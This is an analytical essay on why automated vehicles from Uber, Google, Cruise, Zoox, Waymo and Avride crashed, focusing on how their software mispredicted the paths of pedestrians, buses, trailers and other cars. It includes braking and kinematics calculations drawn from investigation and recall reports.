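The ordinary stopping-distance formula applies only if the brakes reach full force at once. Under Uber's jerk limit, deceleration took 7/5 = 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum. A stop from 44.6 mph (19.94 meters per second) therefore consists of 1.4 seconds of increasing deceleration, followed by constant deceleration at the maximum.

While the braking builds up, the car loses ½ × 5 × 1.4² = 4.9 meters per second of speed and travels

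19.94 × 1.4 − (5 × 1.4³)/6 = 25.6 meters.

It then brakes at a constant 7 meters per second squared from its remaining speed of 15.04 meters per second, which takes

15.04² / (2 × 7) = 16.2 meters.

The total is about 42 meters, or 137 feet. Without the jerk limit it would be about 28 meters.

At a steady 44.6 mph, the car covers 42 meters in 2.1 seconds, so a correct prediction about 2.1 seconds before impact would have let it stop within its own limits. Because the car was already slowing for its turn, it was slightly closer to Herzberg than this assumes and would have needed the prediction nearer 2.2 seconds before impact. The calculation also leaves out any delay in the computer or the brakes.

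At 2.5 seconds before impact, when the software predicted that a bicycle would continue along the next lane, the car was about 47 meters away. If the software had predicted a crossing instead, the car could have stopped with around five meters to spare. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 meters away and could have stopped by decelerating at about 3 meters per second squared, less than half the limit. Even if the software had taken another second to confirm the crossing, the car could have stopped in time.

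At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car had about 22 meters left in which to stop. That required braking at 8.4 meters per second squared, which was more than the software allowed but less than the car could do. Police found that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 meters per second squared, on that stretch of road.

Removing action suppression alone would have made a limited difference. If the software had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, as hard as its two limits allowed, the car would still have hit Herzberg at roughly 30 to 35 mph instead of 39, because the braking would not have had time to reach full force. With the higher jerk limit that Uber adopted later, the impact speed would have been below 25 mph. The failure to predict her path in the preceding four seconds mattered more than the one-second suppression.

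The Volvo's factory-installed emergency braking might have prevented the crash even that late, but Uber disabled it whenever its own software was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. Its system began braking 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided her in 17 of them, because slowing the car gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph.

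Volvo ran the simulation itself and assumed ideal sensor performance. Its system could avoid or soften pedestrian collisions only at speeds up to 43 mph, which was about the car's speed at that point. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organization, provided some independent support when it replicated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

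### The five questions applied to Herzberg's crossing

Uber knew before the crash that people cross roads away from crosswalks. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, the company trained its operators on jaywalkers, bicyclists, animals and drivers who break the rules. Trainees practiced scanning for jaywalkers on a closed course, using motorized dummies as pedestrians. Operators, including the one in the crash, told investigators that they "routinely" encountered jaywalkers while the software was driving. The NTSB's analysis uses the weaker word "occasionally", but either frequency would be enough to make the behavior familiar.

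A brick pattern on the median looked like a path, and four signs there told pedestrians not to cross. Cities usually put up such signs only where they expect people to try crossing. Bruce Landsberg, then the NTSB's vice chairman, said in a separate statement that more than 70 percent of pedestrian deaths occur between intersections and nearly 75 percent occur in darkness.

Some evidence, though, suggests that the crossing was hard to predict. That stretch of road had no recorded pedestrian injuries or deaths in the previous ten years. Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and had not hit a pedestrian in any of them. In *Death By Uber 4*, the human-factors specialist Marc Green argues that nobody could predict that a pedestrian would appear so far from an intersection and walk directly into the car's path.

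Green is right if the claim is that nobody could have known Herzberg would cross there that night. But a developer only had to anticipate that kind of crossing, and Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. Landsberg drew much the same distinction, calling the sequence of events "predictable except for the exact time and place."

The model could predict a midblock crossing for an object consistently labeled as a pedestrian, but apparently not for one labeled vehicle, bicycle or other. Because of how the software classified Herzberg, it could not in practice predict that she would cross. This limitation came from Uber's design, not from the state of the technology. Within six months, Uber had software that correctly predicted her path in Uber's own simulation.

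The system had evidence that Herzberg was crossing in time to act on it. Radar and lidar had located her more than five seconds before impact, with nothing blocking the view, and by 3.9 seconds her positions indicated a crossing. She appears in the forward camera's recording only about two seconds before impact, which may help explain why the system had difficulty classifying her. But lidar and radar do not depend on streetlights, and her path could be estimated earlier from her positions alone.

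The outcome would very probably have been different if the system had expected the crossing. The braking calculation shows that the car could have stopped, and Uber's own simulation, which ran the recorded data through a September 2018 version of its software, supports this. Uber found that the newer version would have classified Herzberg as a pedestrian at about 88 meters, 4.5 seconds before impact. It would have predicted her crossing and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before impact, preventing the crash.

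The simulation provides limited evidence. Uber ran it after the crash, when its engineers knew exactly which case the software had to handle, and the NTSB reported the results as Uber gave them. The new version also contained several changes, some unrelated to path prediction, so the simulation does not isolate the effect of any one change. The braking calculation avoids this problem by changing only the prediction, but it assumes that the software could track the pedestrian reliably.

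The car could probably have acted on the prediction with little downside. Someone who is partway across the road and still moving toward the car's lane is much more likely to enter it than someone standing at the curb. Some people stop between lanes to let a car pass, so an immediate emergency stop might not have been justified. But at 3.9 seconds the car needed only moderate braking, and it could have released the brakes if Herzberg had stopped.

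*Fast or Accurate?* (Cooper and Levy, 2022) examines the trade-off between deciding quickly and waiting for a more accurate view of the surroundings. It treats the Tempe crash as a case of unresolved disagreement among sensors. Slowing down to resolve the disagreement would probably have been safe. On this view, the changing labels were another reason to slow down, even before the software could tell where Herzberg was going.

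It is harder to say how often such a rule would have slowed the car unnecessarily, since Uber has not published figures on this. If labels changed constantly on ordinary streets, braking at every change would have made the car hard to use and might have caused rear-end crashes. The case for acting on a sideways movement toward the car's lane is stronger, because it is a more specific warning than a changing label.

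### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all public-road testing the day after the crash. A week later, Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test in the state. When Uber resumed in December 2018, it used a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh and drove at no more than 25 mph.

The revised software kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and it could treat crossing midblock as a pedestrian's possible goal. Uber removed action suppression and allowed the car to brake hard even when braking could reduce the force of a crash but not prevent it. It also raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 meters per second cubed. With the new limit, stopping from 44.6 mph would take about 32 meters instead of 42, and stopping from 25 mph would take about 11.

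The Volvo safety systems now stayed on while Uber's software was driving. Uber changed the frequency of its radars to prevent interference, and worked with Volvo on rules for which system's braking command would take priority. These changes suggest the incompatibility had been solvable, although they do not show how much work that took.

Uber reported that removing action suppression had not increased false alarms, but it was testing on a short loop at 25 mph, and the result may not hold on a 45 mph road. Uber also shortened the suppression period gradually and tested the effects before removing it, so it could not safely have removed suppression all at once just before the crash.

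Uber had planned some technical and operational changes before the crash, according to the NTSB. The investigators did not specify which, so these plans do not show that Uber already knew about the prediction problem.

### The operator and the developmental system

The strongest evidence for a different explanation of the crash is the operator's behavior. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause. Her phone streamed a television show throughout the trip. She looked down toward the center console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, and she glanced there 23 times in the last three minutes. Her final glance began about six seconds before impact and ended about one second before it.

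The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash. The lower figure allows for the curve before the crash site, which might have drawn a driver's eyes away from Herzberg until 3.9 seconds before impact. The NTSB calculated that the operator could have waited 1.9 seconds from that point and still stopped in time. That calculation appears cautious, because at 0.92 g the car needed only about 70 feet to stop, so the operator could have waited about 2.6 seconds.

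Green nevertheless argues that some normal drivers would have hit Herzberg. Her clothes and bicycle were hard to see at night, and few drivers would have expected someone there. The police visibility test does not settle this. An officer spotted a colleague standing in for Herzberg from 637 feet away, but was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for.

Green also objects to calling the operator the probable cause. Uber had much more time and far greater resources to prevent the crash, and research had already shown that people are poor at monitoring a system that usually works. The NTSB discussed the same research and attributed the operator's distraction to automation complacency, the tendency to pay less attention to a machine as it proves reliable. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. Uber had also cut the number of operators per car from two to one about five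 months before the crash, and its managers rarely reviewed the videos that would have revealed phone use.

This criticism is persuasive about Uber's responsibility, but the operator's conduct still matters. Either an attentive operator or a correct prediction would probably have prevented the crash, so the NTSB's choice of probable cause does not show that the prediction failure was unimportant. Uber relied on the operator to handle the situations its software could not, and the software alerted her only 0.2 seconds before impact.

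According to Ryan et al., prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled the family's civil claim out of court. Neither outcome required a court to rule on whether Uber should have modeled the crossing.

Uber's other defense is that the system was still in development. The NTSB accepted that such systems will contain errors and that one purpose of testing is to find them, so it is unreasonable to expect Uber's software to have classified every pedestrian correctly in March 2018. But being in development is a much weaker excuse for testing at 45 mph, at night, on a road where people crossed midblock, with Volvo's emergency braking disabled and a single, poorly supervised operator as the main backup. Until its software could predict such crossings reliably, Uber could have driven more slowly or kept the second operator.

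## Other drivers and vehicles that did not move as predicted

Uber's software predicted that Herzberg would travel along the lane she was in, even as she walked across it. Automated cars have made similar mistakes about other vehicles, which are easier to detect than pedestrians and follow stricter rules. Some wrongly predicted whether drivers would give way or turn as their lane required. Others wrongly predicted how a vehicle moves when it has a joint in the middle or is being pulled by a tow truck.

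The companies' statements and recall reports on the five crashes below usually describe the wrong prediction in a sentence or two, without a second-by-second record like the one for Tempe. They therefore often show what the software got wrong, but not how early it could have made the correct prediction.

### Google's car and the bus

On February 14, 2016, a test car from Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo later that year, was preparing to turn right on El Camino Real in Mountain View, California. According to Waymo's *Scenes from the streets* (2016), some right-hand lanes there are wide enough for two lines of traffic, so a car that waits in the middle of the lane to turn right holds up the cars behind it. A few weeks earlier, engineers had enabled the software to hug the curb before such turns, as human drivers do.

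A Google self-driving car moved to the curb, where sandbags around a storm drain blocked its path. It stopped, let other vehicles pass, and then angled back toward the center of the lane at about 2 mph. A bus was approaching from behind at 15 mph. The software had detected the bus but predicted that it would yield because the car was ahead. The bus kept going, and the car hit its side. Nobody was hurt. The Los Angeles Times' *Video shows Google self-driving car hitting bus in Silicon Valley* (2016) listed damage to the car's left front fender, left front wheel and one of its sensors.

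Google accepted "some responsibility" but called the crash a misunderstanding of a kind that human drivers have every day. Its test driver had watched the bus in the mirror and also expected it to slow or stop. This makes the car's prediction understandable, but both predictions depended on how the bus driver would respond to the car's own movement. The bus driver could respond only after noticing that movement, and a car at 2 mph travels only about three feet in a second.

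The bus's speed was evidence against the prediction that it would let the car in. A bus braking gently, at 2 meters per second squared, needs about 37 feet to stop from 15 mph. Once the bus was less than 37 feet away and had not slowed, its driver was probably not planning to let the car in. The car could still have stopped within about two feet, including half a second to react.

Waiting would also have delayed the car by less than four seconds, since even a 60-foot bus passes a stationary car in that time at 15 mph. If nine in ten bus drivers would have yielded, that delay was worth accepting to remove a one-in-ten chance of a collision. A car that never expects anyone to yield could be stuck at the curb for a long time in heavy traffic, but it can edge out and wait for the other driver to slow before continuing.

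Everyone knows that some drivers don't let others in, and the software could presumably represent a bus that kept its speed, but it gave that possibility too little weight. Google simulated the crash and thousands of variations, then changed the software, without a recall, to treat buses and other large vehicles as less likely to yield. The first recall by a robotaxi operator came six years later (McFarland, 2022, *Cruise recalls its robotaxis after passenger injured in crash*).

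### Cruise's left turn across an oncoming car

That recall followed a crash in San Francisco at about 11 p.m. on June 3, 2022. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, had received its permit to charge for driverless rides only a day earlier (Hope, 2022, *Cruise Updates Software in 80 Robotaxis After Crash*). One of its robotaxis was making an unprotected left turn, meaning it had no green arrow and oncoming traffic could still proceed. A Toyota was approaching from the opposite direction at about 40 mph, in a bus and right-turn lane with a 25 mph limit.

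In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), Cruise said that the software predicted the Toyota would turn right, into the path of the robotaxi. A safety feature called the "reflexive planner" braked hard to avoid a front-end collision. The Toyota then left the turn lane, went straight through the intersection and hit the robotaxi's right rear side. Hope reported that two people were injured, and McFarland called the damage "major" and the passengers' injuries minor.

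Braking was a good response to a car turning right and a bad one to a car going straight, because it left the robotaxi in the intersection. The Toyota's lane suggested a right turn, but its speed suggested otherwise. On a curve with a radius of r, a car at speed v needs a sideways acceleration of v²/r. For a right turn with a radius of 15 meters at 40 mph (17.9 meters per second), that is

17.9² / 15 ≈ 21 meters per second squared,

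or about 2.2 g, which is more than twice what ordinary tires can provide. At a brisk 0.5 g, the car could take the turn at no more than about 19 mph. To slow to that speed, a driver braking at 3 meters per second squared would have to begin about 135 feet before the corner. Even at 7 meters per second squared, the driver would need about 58 feet.

The Toyota could not have made the right turn if it was still traveling at 40 mph within 58 feet of the corner. Cruise gave no distances, so it is uncertain whether the software could have ruled out the turn when it commanded the car to brake. Cruise presented the Toyota driver's speeding as part of what made the event exceptional, but the speeding was also a reason to doubt the prediction that the Toyota would turn.

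Cruise's defense was that the software had to choose between two risks and chose the one with less potential for a serious collision. This could be correct even if the Toyota was more likely to go straight. Let q be the probability that it goes straight, H_s the harm if the robotaxi has stopped in its way, and H_r the harm if the robotaxi continues and the Toyota turns into it. Stopping is the better choice when

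(1 − q)·H_r > q·H_s.

If the front-end collision would be three times as harmful, stopping is better when q is below 75 percent. The robotaxi could have avoided both risks by waiting a few seconds for the Toyota to pass before turning, provided that its sensors could detect the Toyota early enough.

Cruise also pointed out that this was the only such crash in more than 123,560 driverless unprotected left turns. That figure is a poor measure of how often drivers go straight from a turn lane, since most who do so hit nobody. The behavior was surely known beforehand. It happened again in February 2026, when a car in Dallas went straight from a turn lane into the path of another company's automated car, according to a report reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*.

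The police found the Toyota's driver most at fault. Cruise wrote in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2022) that it filed the recall at NHTSA's suggestion. *GM's Cruise recalls, revises self-driving software after crash* (Shepardson, 2022) quotes NHTSA as saying the software could "incorrectly predict another vehicle's path or be insufficiently reactive" to a sudden change of path. Predicting the wrong path and reacting too little to a change are different faults. A system that had predicted the right turn but allowed for the other path might have released the brakes when the Toyota moved over.

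The recall covered 80 vehicles. Cruise first switched off unprotected left turns throughout its fleet and reduced the area where its cars drove. On July 6 it released software with better predictions, and determined that a car running this version would have taken a different path and avoided the crash. Like Uber when it simulated the Tempe crash, Cruise was testing a release with several changes against a case it already knew.

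### Zoox and the car that stopped

Google's software predicted that a driver would yield, but the driver did not. A robotaxi from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, crashed in Las Vegas on April 8, 2025, after its software wrongly predicted that another driver would not yield.

A passenger car approached an empty Zoox robotaxi from the side. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Amazon's Zoox recalls robotaxi for software update after Las Vegas crash*, Zoox said that the robotaxi predicted the car would proceed, so it slowed and steered right. The car instead stopped in the shoulder lane to let the robotaxi pass. The robotaxi braked hard but still hit it. Nobody was injured.

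Steering right makes sense if the other car moves on, because the robotaxi can then pass behind it, but it takes the robotaxi toward the car if the car stops. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), Zoox described the fault as an "inaccurately confident prediction" that a vehicle edging out of a driveway would continue into the robotaxi's lane. The software may well have included the possibility of a stop but given it too little weight to affect the plan.

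Zoox's two accounts of the other car differ slightly. The company said publicly that the car was "quickly approaching", but its recall report was about vehicles that creep out of a driveway and then stop. NHTSA (2025) also described the other vehicle as approaching slowly. The difference matters because a fast approach is a good reason to expect a car to pull out, whereas drivers who creep forward are often only trying to see past a parked car or a hedge, and most of them stop.

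Braking without steering would have given the Zoox vehicle more time to see whether the other car would pull out or stop. A car at 40 mph that brakes at 4 meters per second squared for one second slows to about 31 mph. It can then stop more easily if the other car pulls out, or drive on if the other car stops. Braking this way has little downside, even though the car would also slow at many driveways where nobody pulls out. Braking alone might not have been enough if the other car had appeared very late, and Zoox has not published the distances.

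Zoox found that the problem occurred only above 40 mph. At lower speeds, the software probably had time to correct a wrong prediction. With a half-second reaction time and braking at 7 meters per second squared, a car needs about 104 feet to stop from 40 mph and 64 feet from 30 mph.

The company paused all driverless driving on the day of the crash and resumed it two days later on slower routes. By April 17 it had updated the software in every vehicle on public roads, and its recall covered 270 vehicles. The company did not explain in its report how the new software changed the prediction.

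This crash suggests that always expecting the worst of other drivers does not necessarily make a car safe. Software that expects everyone to pull out will sometimes swerve around people who are waiting. Formal bounds on what others may do avoid this problem only if the car's response is safe for every movement within the bounds, including the harmless ones.

### Why a trailer does not follow its truck

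Predicting the path of a trailer should be easier than predicting what a driver will decide, because the trailer's motion follows from geometry. Its wheels roll forward but do not slide sideways, so it turns only as the hitch pulls its front end to one side. *Parking Assistance for Trailer-Truck Transport Vehicles Using Sensor Fusion and Motion Planning* (2026) gives the standard equation:

dψ_t/dt = (v / L)·sin(ψ − ψ_t)

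Here ψ is the heading of the front unit, ψ_t is the heading of the trailer, v is the speed and L is the length of the trailer. In *A car pulling trailers*, LaValle (2020) measures L from the trailer's rear axle to the hitch. This simple form assumes that the hitch is at the center of the front unit's rear axle.

Suppose a bus with a joint in the middle is pulling out of a stop at 3 meters per second, about 7 mph. Its front section has turned 30 degrees to the left, its rear section still points straight ahead, and L is 6 meters. The rear section is then turning at

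(3 / 6)·sin 30° = 0.25 radians per second,

or about 14 degrees per second. In the next half second, the joint travels 1.5 meters along its new heading, which moves it 75 centimeters to the left. The rear section turns about 6 degrees, and its axle moves 1.3 meters forward but only 8 centimeters to the left. The front is already entering the next lane while the rear wheels are still rolling along the curb.

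If the front section now holds its heading, the angle between the two sections, β, shrinks with the distance traveled, s, from its starting value β₀:

tan(β/2) = tan(β₀/2)·e^(−s/L)

After 6 meters, the angle between the front and rear sections has fallen from 30 degrees to about 11. The rear straightens out gradually and cuts the corner, so software that assumes the rear follows the front's path predicts the wrong position for it.

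The equation is an approximation. *An Iterative Algorithm to Symbolically Derive Generalized n-Trailer Vehicle Kinematics* (2025) compared a model of this type with one that includes forces and found the model without forces reasonable at low speeds and with gentle steering, but less accurate when the tires slip. Either model is adequate for a bus leaving a stop.

A formula that treats a truck and its trailer as one rigid box can also miss a coming collision. In *Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles*, Behera, Kharrazi and colleagues (2025) simulated 30 cases in which a truck with a semitrailer cut in front of a car. A formula that gave the truck and trailer separate headings identified 14 of the 15 sideswipe collisions, while an existing formula for rigid vehicles identified 7. The cases were randomly generated, so they do not show how often the difference would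 matter on real roads.

### Cruise and the articulated bus

On March 23, 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco came up behind an articulated city bus that was pulling out of a stop. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the car initially detected both sections of the bus. As the bus moved into the car's lane, its rear section hid the front one, and then the bus slowed. The software inferred that the hidden front section was still moving forward in traffic and that the rear section would move with it. The car braked too late and hit the back of the bus.

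The impact speed was about 10 mph, according to Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls*, and nobody was injured. Cruise called the damage to its car minor, while Claims Journal (2023) called it moderate.

The crash happened partly because the software was designed to account for the bus bending. A simpler program that treated the visible rear section as a separate vehicle would have measured it slowing and might have braked in time. Linking the two sections was sound, but the software used the hidden front section to predict the motion of the visible rear, when it should have done the reverse.

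The general equations in Ljungqvist and Axehill (2019), in *A predictive path-following controller for multi-steered articulated vehicles*, show why. For a hitch at the axle and wheels that do not steer, the speeds of the two sections are related by

v_rear = v_front·cos β.

Because the joint does not stretch, the front section cannot keep moving at traffic speed while the rear slows down. If the rear section is moving at 2 meters per second and the joint is bent by 20 degrees, the front must be moving at 2/0.94, or about 2.1 meters per second. The car's sensors were measuring the rear section's speed, so the software could have calculated the front's speed from it. Instead, the software let a guess about the front section, which it could not detect, override the measurement of the rear.

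The Cruise car could probably have avoided the crash by braking slightly earlier. Losing another 10 mph at 4 meters per second squared takes 2.5 more meters of braking. If the car was traveling at 15 to 25 mph and the bus had stopped, braking that hard 0.2 to 0.4 seconds earlier would have been enough.

Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wrote that the bus's behavior was "reasonable and predictable" and that the company's cars encountered buses like it every day. The software had the evidence it needed, and a careful driver would accept any downsides of braking behind a slowing bus. The answer to all five questions is therefore yes, more clearly than for any other crash in this group.

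Cruise nevertheless described the problem as exceptionally rare, because it occurred only if both sections of the bus were visible at first, the front section then disappeared from view, and the bus slowed within a few seconds. It also said its cars had driven more than 1 million driverless miles without another collision of this kind. But Cruise released the faulty code on January 12, 2023, ten weeks before the crash, so only the miles after that date count as evidence. In the company's simulations, such collisions were extremely unlikely even under very similar conditions, which is better support for its claim.

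The recall covered 300 vehicles. Cruise released a fix two days after the crash and determined that the problem would not recur.

### Waymo and the towed pickup

On December 11, 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was driving straight along a center turn lane, pulling a pickup backward. The pickup stuck out at an angle into the travel lane on the right. A Waymo car approaching from behind in that lane hit the pickup with its left front. The tow truck did not stop, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup.

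According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the unusual angle occurred because the pickup's front wheels were turned to one side. The pickup was facing backward, so these wheels were at the end farthest from the tow truck and kept the pickup from swinging in behind it.

Ljungqvist and Axehill's equations cover trailers with steered wheels too. If the wheels are turned by an angle γ and the hitch is again at the axle, the equation for the trailer's heading becomes

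dψ_t/dt = (v / L)·sin(β − γ) / cos γ.

Behind a truck driving straight, a trailer stops turning when β = γ. An ordinary trailer has γ = 0, so it ends up in line with the truck. A pickup with its wheels turned by 20 degrees would travel at 20 degrees to the tow truck for as long as the wheels stayed turned. If the pickup is two meters wide, its far end is 4.6 meters from the hitch and the tow truck is centered in a 12-foot lane, the pickup's outer corner would reach about two feet into the next lane.

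Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the wrong prediction to the "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two vehicles. Waymo has not said what path its software predicted for the pickup. The software may have predicted that the pickup would line up like an ordinary trailer, or that it would drive in the direction it faced.

Either prediction would soon have been wrong. At 25 mph, an ordinary trailer with an L of 3.6 meters would go from 20 degrees to about 1 degree in one second. If the pickup was still at the same angle a second later, that was evidence that the ordinary equation did not apply, even if the software could not detect which way the wheels pointed. The pickup's tracking history would have been a better basis for predicting its path, because the pickup had been moving steadily down the road at that angle.

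Waymo called the situation exceptionally rare, and a tow this careless probably is. Its engineers could hardly have anticipated this exact case, but the geometry was not new. LaValle notes that a trailer with steered wheels resembles a fire truck, meaning the long ladder trucks that have a second driver steering at the back. The engineers could certainly have foreseen that a vehicle might hang partly into the next lane and stay there.

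Both collisions happened at low relative speeds, so a little braking would probably have prevented them, and slowing behind something that is partly in the lane is rarely wasteful. Neither Waymo car was carrying riders, nobody was injured, and the damage was minor. Because both cars ran the same software, the second repeated the first car's error within minutes. A second human driver might have noticed the pickup even if the first had not.

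Waymo recalled 444 vehicles. It began installing new software nine days after the collisions and finished on January 12, 2024. NHTSA (2024) summarized the defect as a risk that the software would inaccurately predict the movement of a towed vehicle.

### A simpler prediction

In Tempe, projecting Herzberg's movement forward in a straight line would have predicted the crossing that Uber's software missed. The same simple method would have done well in most of these crashes:

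| Crash | What the software predicted | What current motion suggested | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2016 | The bus yields | The bus keeps going | It kept going |
| Cruise, 2022 | The Toyota turns right | The Toyota crosses the intersection | It crossed |
| Zoox, 2025 | The car pulls out | The car pulls out | It stopped |
| Cruise, 2023 | The bus's rear section keeps moving | The rear section keeps slowing | It slowed |
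| Waymo, 2023 | Unpublished, but wrong | The pickup stays at an angle | It stayed at an angle |

These crashes are a biased sample, because they happened when a more elaborate prediction failed. They don't show that software should just extend everyone's current motion. On the many occasions when a driver in a turn lane did turn, or a trailer swung into line, knowing about lanes and trailers helped, and there was no crash to report. Extending current motion would also have failed in Las Vegas, where the car was still approaching before it stopped.

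A more modest conclusion is that the simple prediction should stay among those the software considers, with enough weight that the planner prepares for it. In the two Cruise crashes and the Waymo collisions, the software would have had to keep using what the sensors were already measuring. This would make a car somewhat slower, because it would hesitate more often for drivers who were about to turn or yield anyway. How much slower depends on how quickly the software lowers that weight when a driver begins to slow or a trailer begins to straighten.

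### Avride's lane changes

Some collisions with moving vehicles do not involve a behavior gap. Avride operates robotaxis in Dallas through Uber's app, with an operator in the driver's seat. On May 6, 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride's software after 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, one of which allegedly caused a minor injury. In August, Avride recalled 223 vehicles because the software could steer them into an adjacent lane without yielding to a vehicle there or leaving it enough room.

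One of Avride's crashes in Austin looks much like Google's bus crash. According to an April 2026 report on Platform Aeronaut, a stationary work truck was blocking an Avride car's lane. The car signaled, began to move left, and hit the side of a pickup driving straight ahead in the next lane. Google's crash can be classified because the company said its car wrongly predicted that the bus would yield. Avride has not published what its software predicted the pickup would do, so it is unclear whether a wrong prediction caused its crash too.

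The available evidence points mostly to the planner. Almost any behavior model would rate a pickup continuing along its lane as the most likely outcome. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), Avride described a remedy that prevents lane changes "when potential traffic conflicts are identified." This suggests that the older software could identify at least some conflicts and change lanes anyway, although the conflict check may have been new.

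The investigation covered more than lane changes. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which set out the reasons for opening it, videos showed Avride's cars hitting stationary objects that partly blocked their lane. Those objects had no future movement to mispredict, so the cause of those crashes must be in perception or planning. NHTSA wrote that the crashes might indicate "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence". Its letter acknowledging the recall is titled *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Vehicle Movement* (2026), which refers to the movement of Avride's own cars. But its summaries of the Waymo and Zoox recalls cite inaccurate predictions about other vehicles.

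There is also some evidence of a wrong expectation. An assertive lane change in slow traffic usually relies on another driver making room, as Google's software predicted the bus driver would. Avride gave the cause as "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence", wording similar to Zoox's. But this describes confidence in the car's own maneuver, and that confidence could come from a wrong prediction, a badly set threshold or a failure to detect the other vehicle.

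Avride could settle the question by replaying each crash with the other vehicle's actual path in place of the predicted one. If the software still changes lanes, the planner is at fault. Otherwise, the software either predicted the wrong path or missed the vehicle altogether. Until such results are public, the lane-change crashes are better classed as probable planning failures, though a few of the 16 may have been behavior gaps.

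Avride said that its incidents per mile had fallen steadily, according to The Machine Record, a register of automated-system incidents. It had released three updates to address the problem between January and March 2026, before the investigation began, and finished installing them on April 27. Another update warns the operator of a possible collision, because the older software could begin these maneuvers with little warning.

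The right repair depends on whether the fault is in prediction or planning. Better predictions would not help if the planner changes lanes despite a predicted conflict. Avride's new rule against changing lanes when the software identifies a conflict would not have prevented the Google car's collision with the bus, because Google's software predicted that the bus would yield and so identified no conflict.

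## San Francisco 2023: a collision between two other road users

In the earlier crashes, the software was usually wrong about what one road user would do next. On October 2, 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco was tracking a pedestrian and a car approaching her in the next lane. It predicted a path for each but did not account for a possible collision between them. The other car hit the pedestrian and threw her in front of the Cruise car, which then hit her too.

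Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to investigate the technical causes of the crash. Cruise (2024) released a redacted version of Exponent's report in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides in the state. The filing also contains a law firm's report on how Cruise dealt with regulators. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the timelines from the two reports. Koopman is much more critical of Cruise's software than Exponent is.

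### Eight seconds on Fifth Street

At about 9:29 p.m., the empty robotaxi was waiting at a red light to cross Market Street, with a Nissan Sentra in the lane to its left. The robotaxi's system had tracked the pedestrian as she crossed Market Street against a "Do Not Walk" signal. When the light turned green, both cars set off. The pedestrian then stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection, also against the signal, and walked from the robotaxi's right to its left.

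| Seconds before contact | Robotaxi's speed (mph) | Event | Robotaxi's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.9 | 5.5 | Pedestrian enters the crosswalk | Soon predicts that she will cross its lane, and keeps accelerating |
| 5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | Keeps accelerating |
| 4.8 | About 15 | The Nissan approaches her | Predicts paths consistent with a collision between them |
| 4.7 | 15.0 | She stops in the Nissan's lane | Moves slightly to the right within its own lane |
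| 2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | None |
| 2.0 | 17.6 | The Nissan is carrying her | Begins to lose track of her |
| 1.17 | 17.9 | She separates from the Nissan | None |
| 0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane | Keeps accelerating slightly |
| 0.25 | 19.1 | | Commands braking and steers right |
| 0 | 18.6 | The robotaxi hits her | |

The pedestrian stopped because oncoming traffic blocked the rest of the crosswalk. According to Exponent, she seemed to be waving or signaling to that traffic and did not appear to look toward the Nissan. The Nissan's driver did not brake before hitting her. She was on the car's hood and then its roof for about 1.7 seconds, while it veered left across the centerline and back to the right. She landed face down in the left part of the robotaxi's lane.

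By then the system was tracking her only intermittently. The car braked because the system detected something in the road ahead, but it slowed by only 0.5 mph before hitting her. It stopped, then started moving again with her underneath. The Nissan's driver fled. Police found that driver most at fault and also cited the pedestrian.

### The possibility the software left out

Cruise's software correctly detected, classified and tracked the Nissan and the pedestrian until the Nissan hit her. Uber's software in Tempe, by contrast, never labeled Herzberg a pedestrian. Cruise's software compared the predicted paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian with the robotaxi's planned path. But Exponent found that in planning that path, the software "did not consider the potential of a collision" between the Nissan and the pedestrian. When they collided, it was still predicting that neither would enter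 the robotaxi's lane.

The behavior gap was therefore a pedestrian being knocked back into the robotaxi's lane by another vehicle. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, infers that the software could not represent the result of such an impact. If so, it could not have predicted that she would return this way, even with more evidence about the Nissan's speed or her position.

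### Predicting road users separately and together

Many prediction methods forecast each road user separately, which researchers call marginal prediction. If s₁ is the first road user's future path, s₂ the second's, and so on, the probability of a whole scene is then the product given in *Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025):

p(s₁)·p(s₂)·…·p(s_n)

Joint prediction instead gives a probability, p(s₁, s₂, …, s_n), to each combination of paths. Software that forecasts each road user's path separately can still use everyone's past movement in each forecast, but *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) notes that this does not make the predicted futures consistent with one another.

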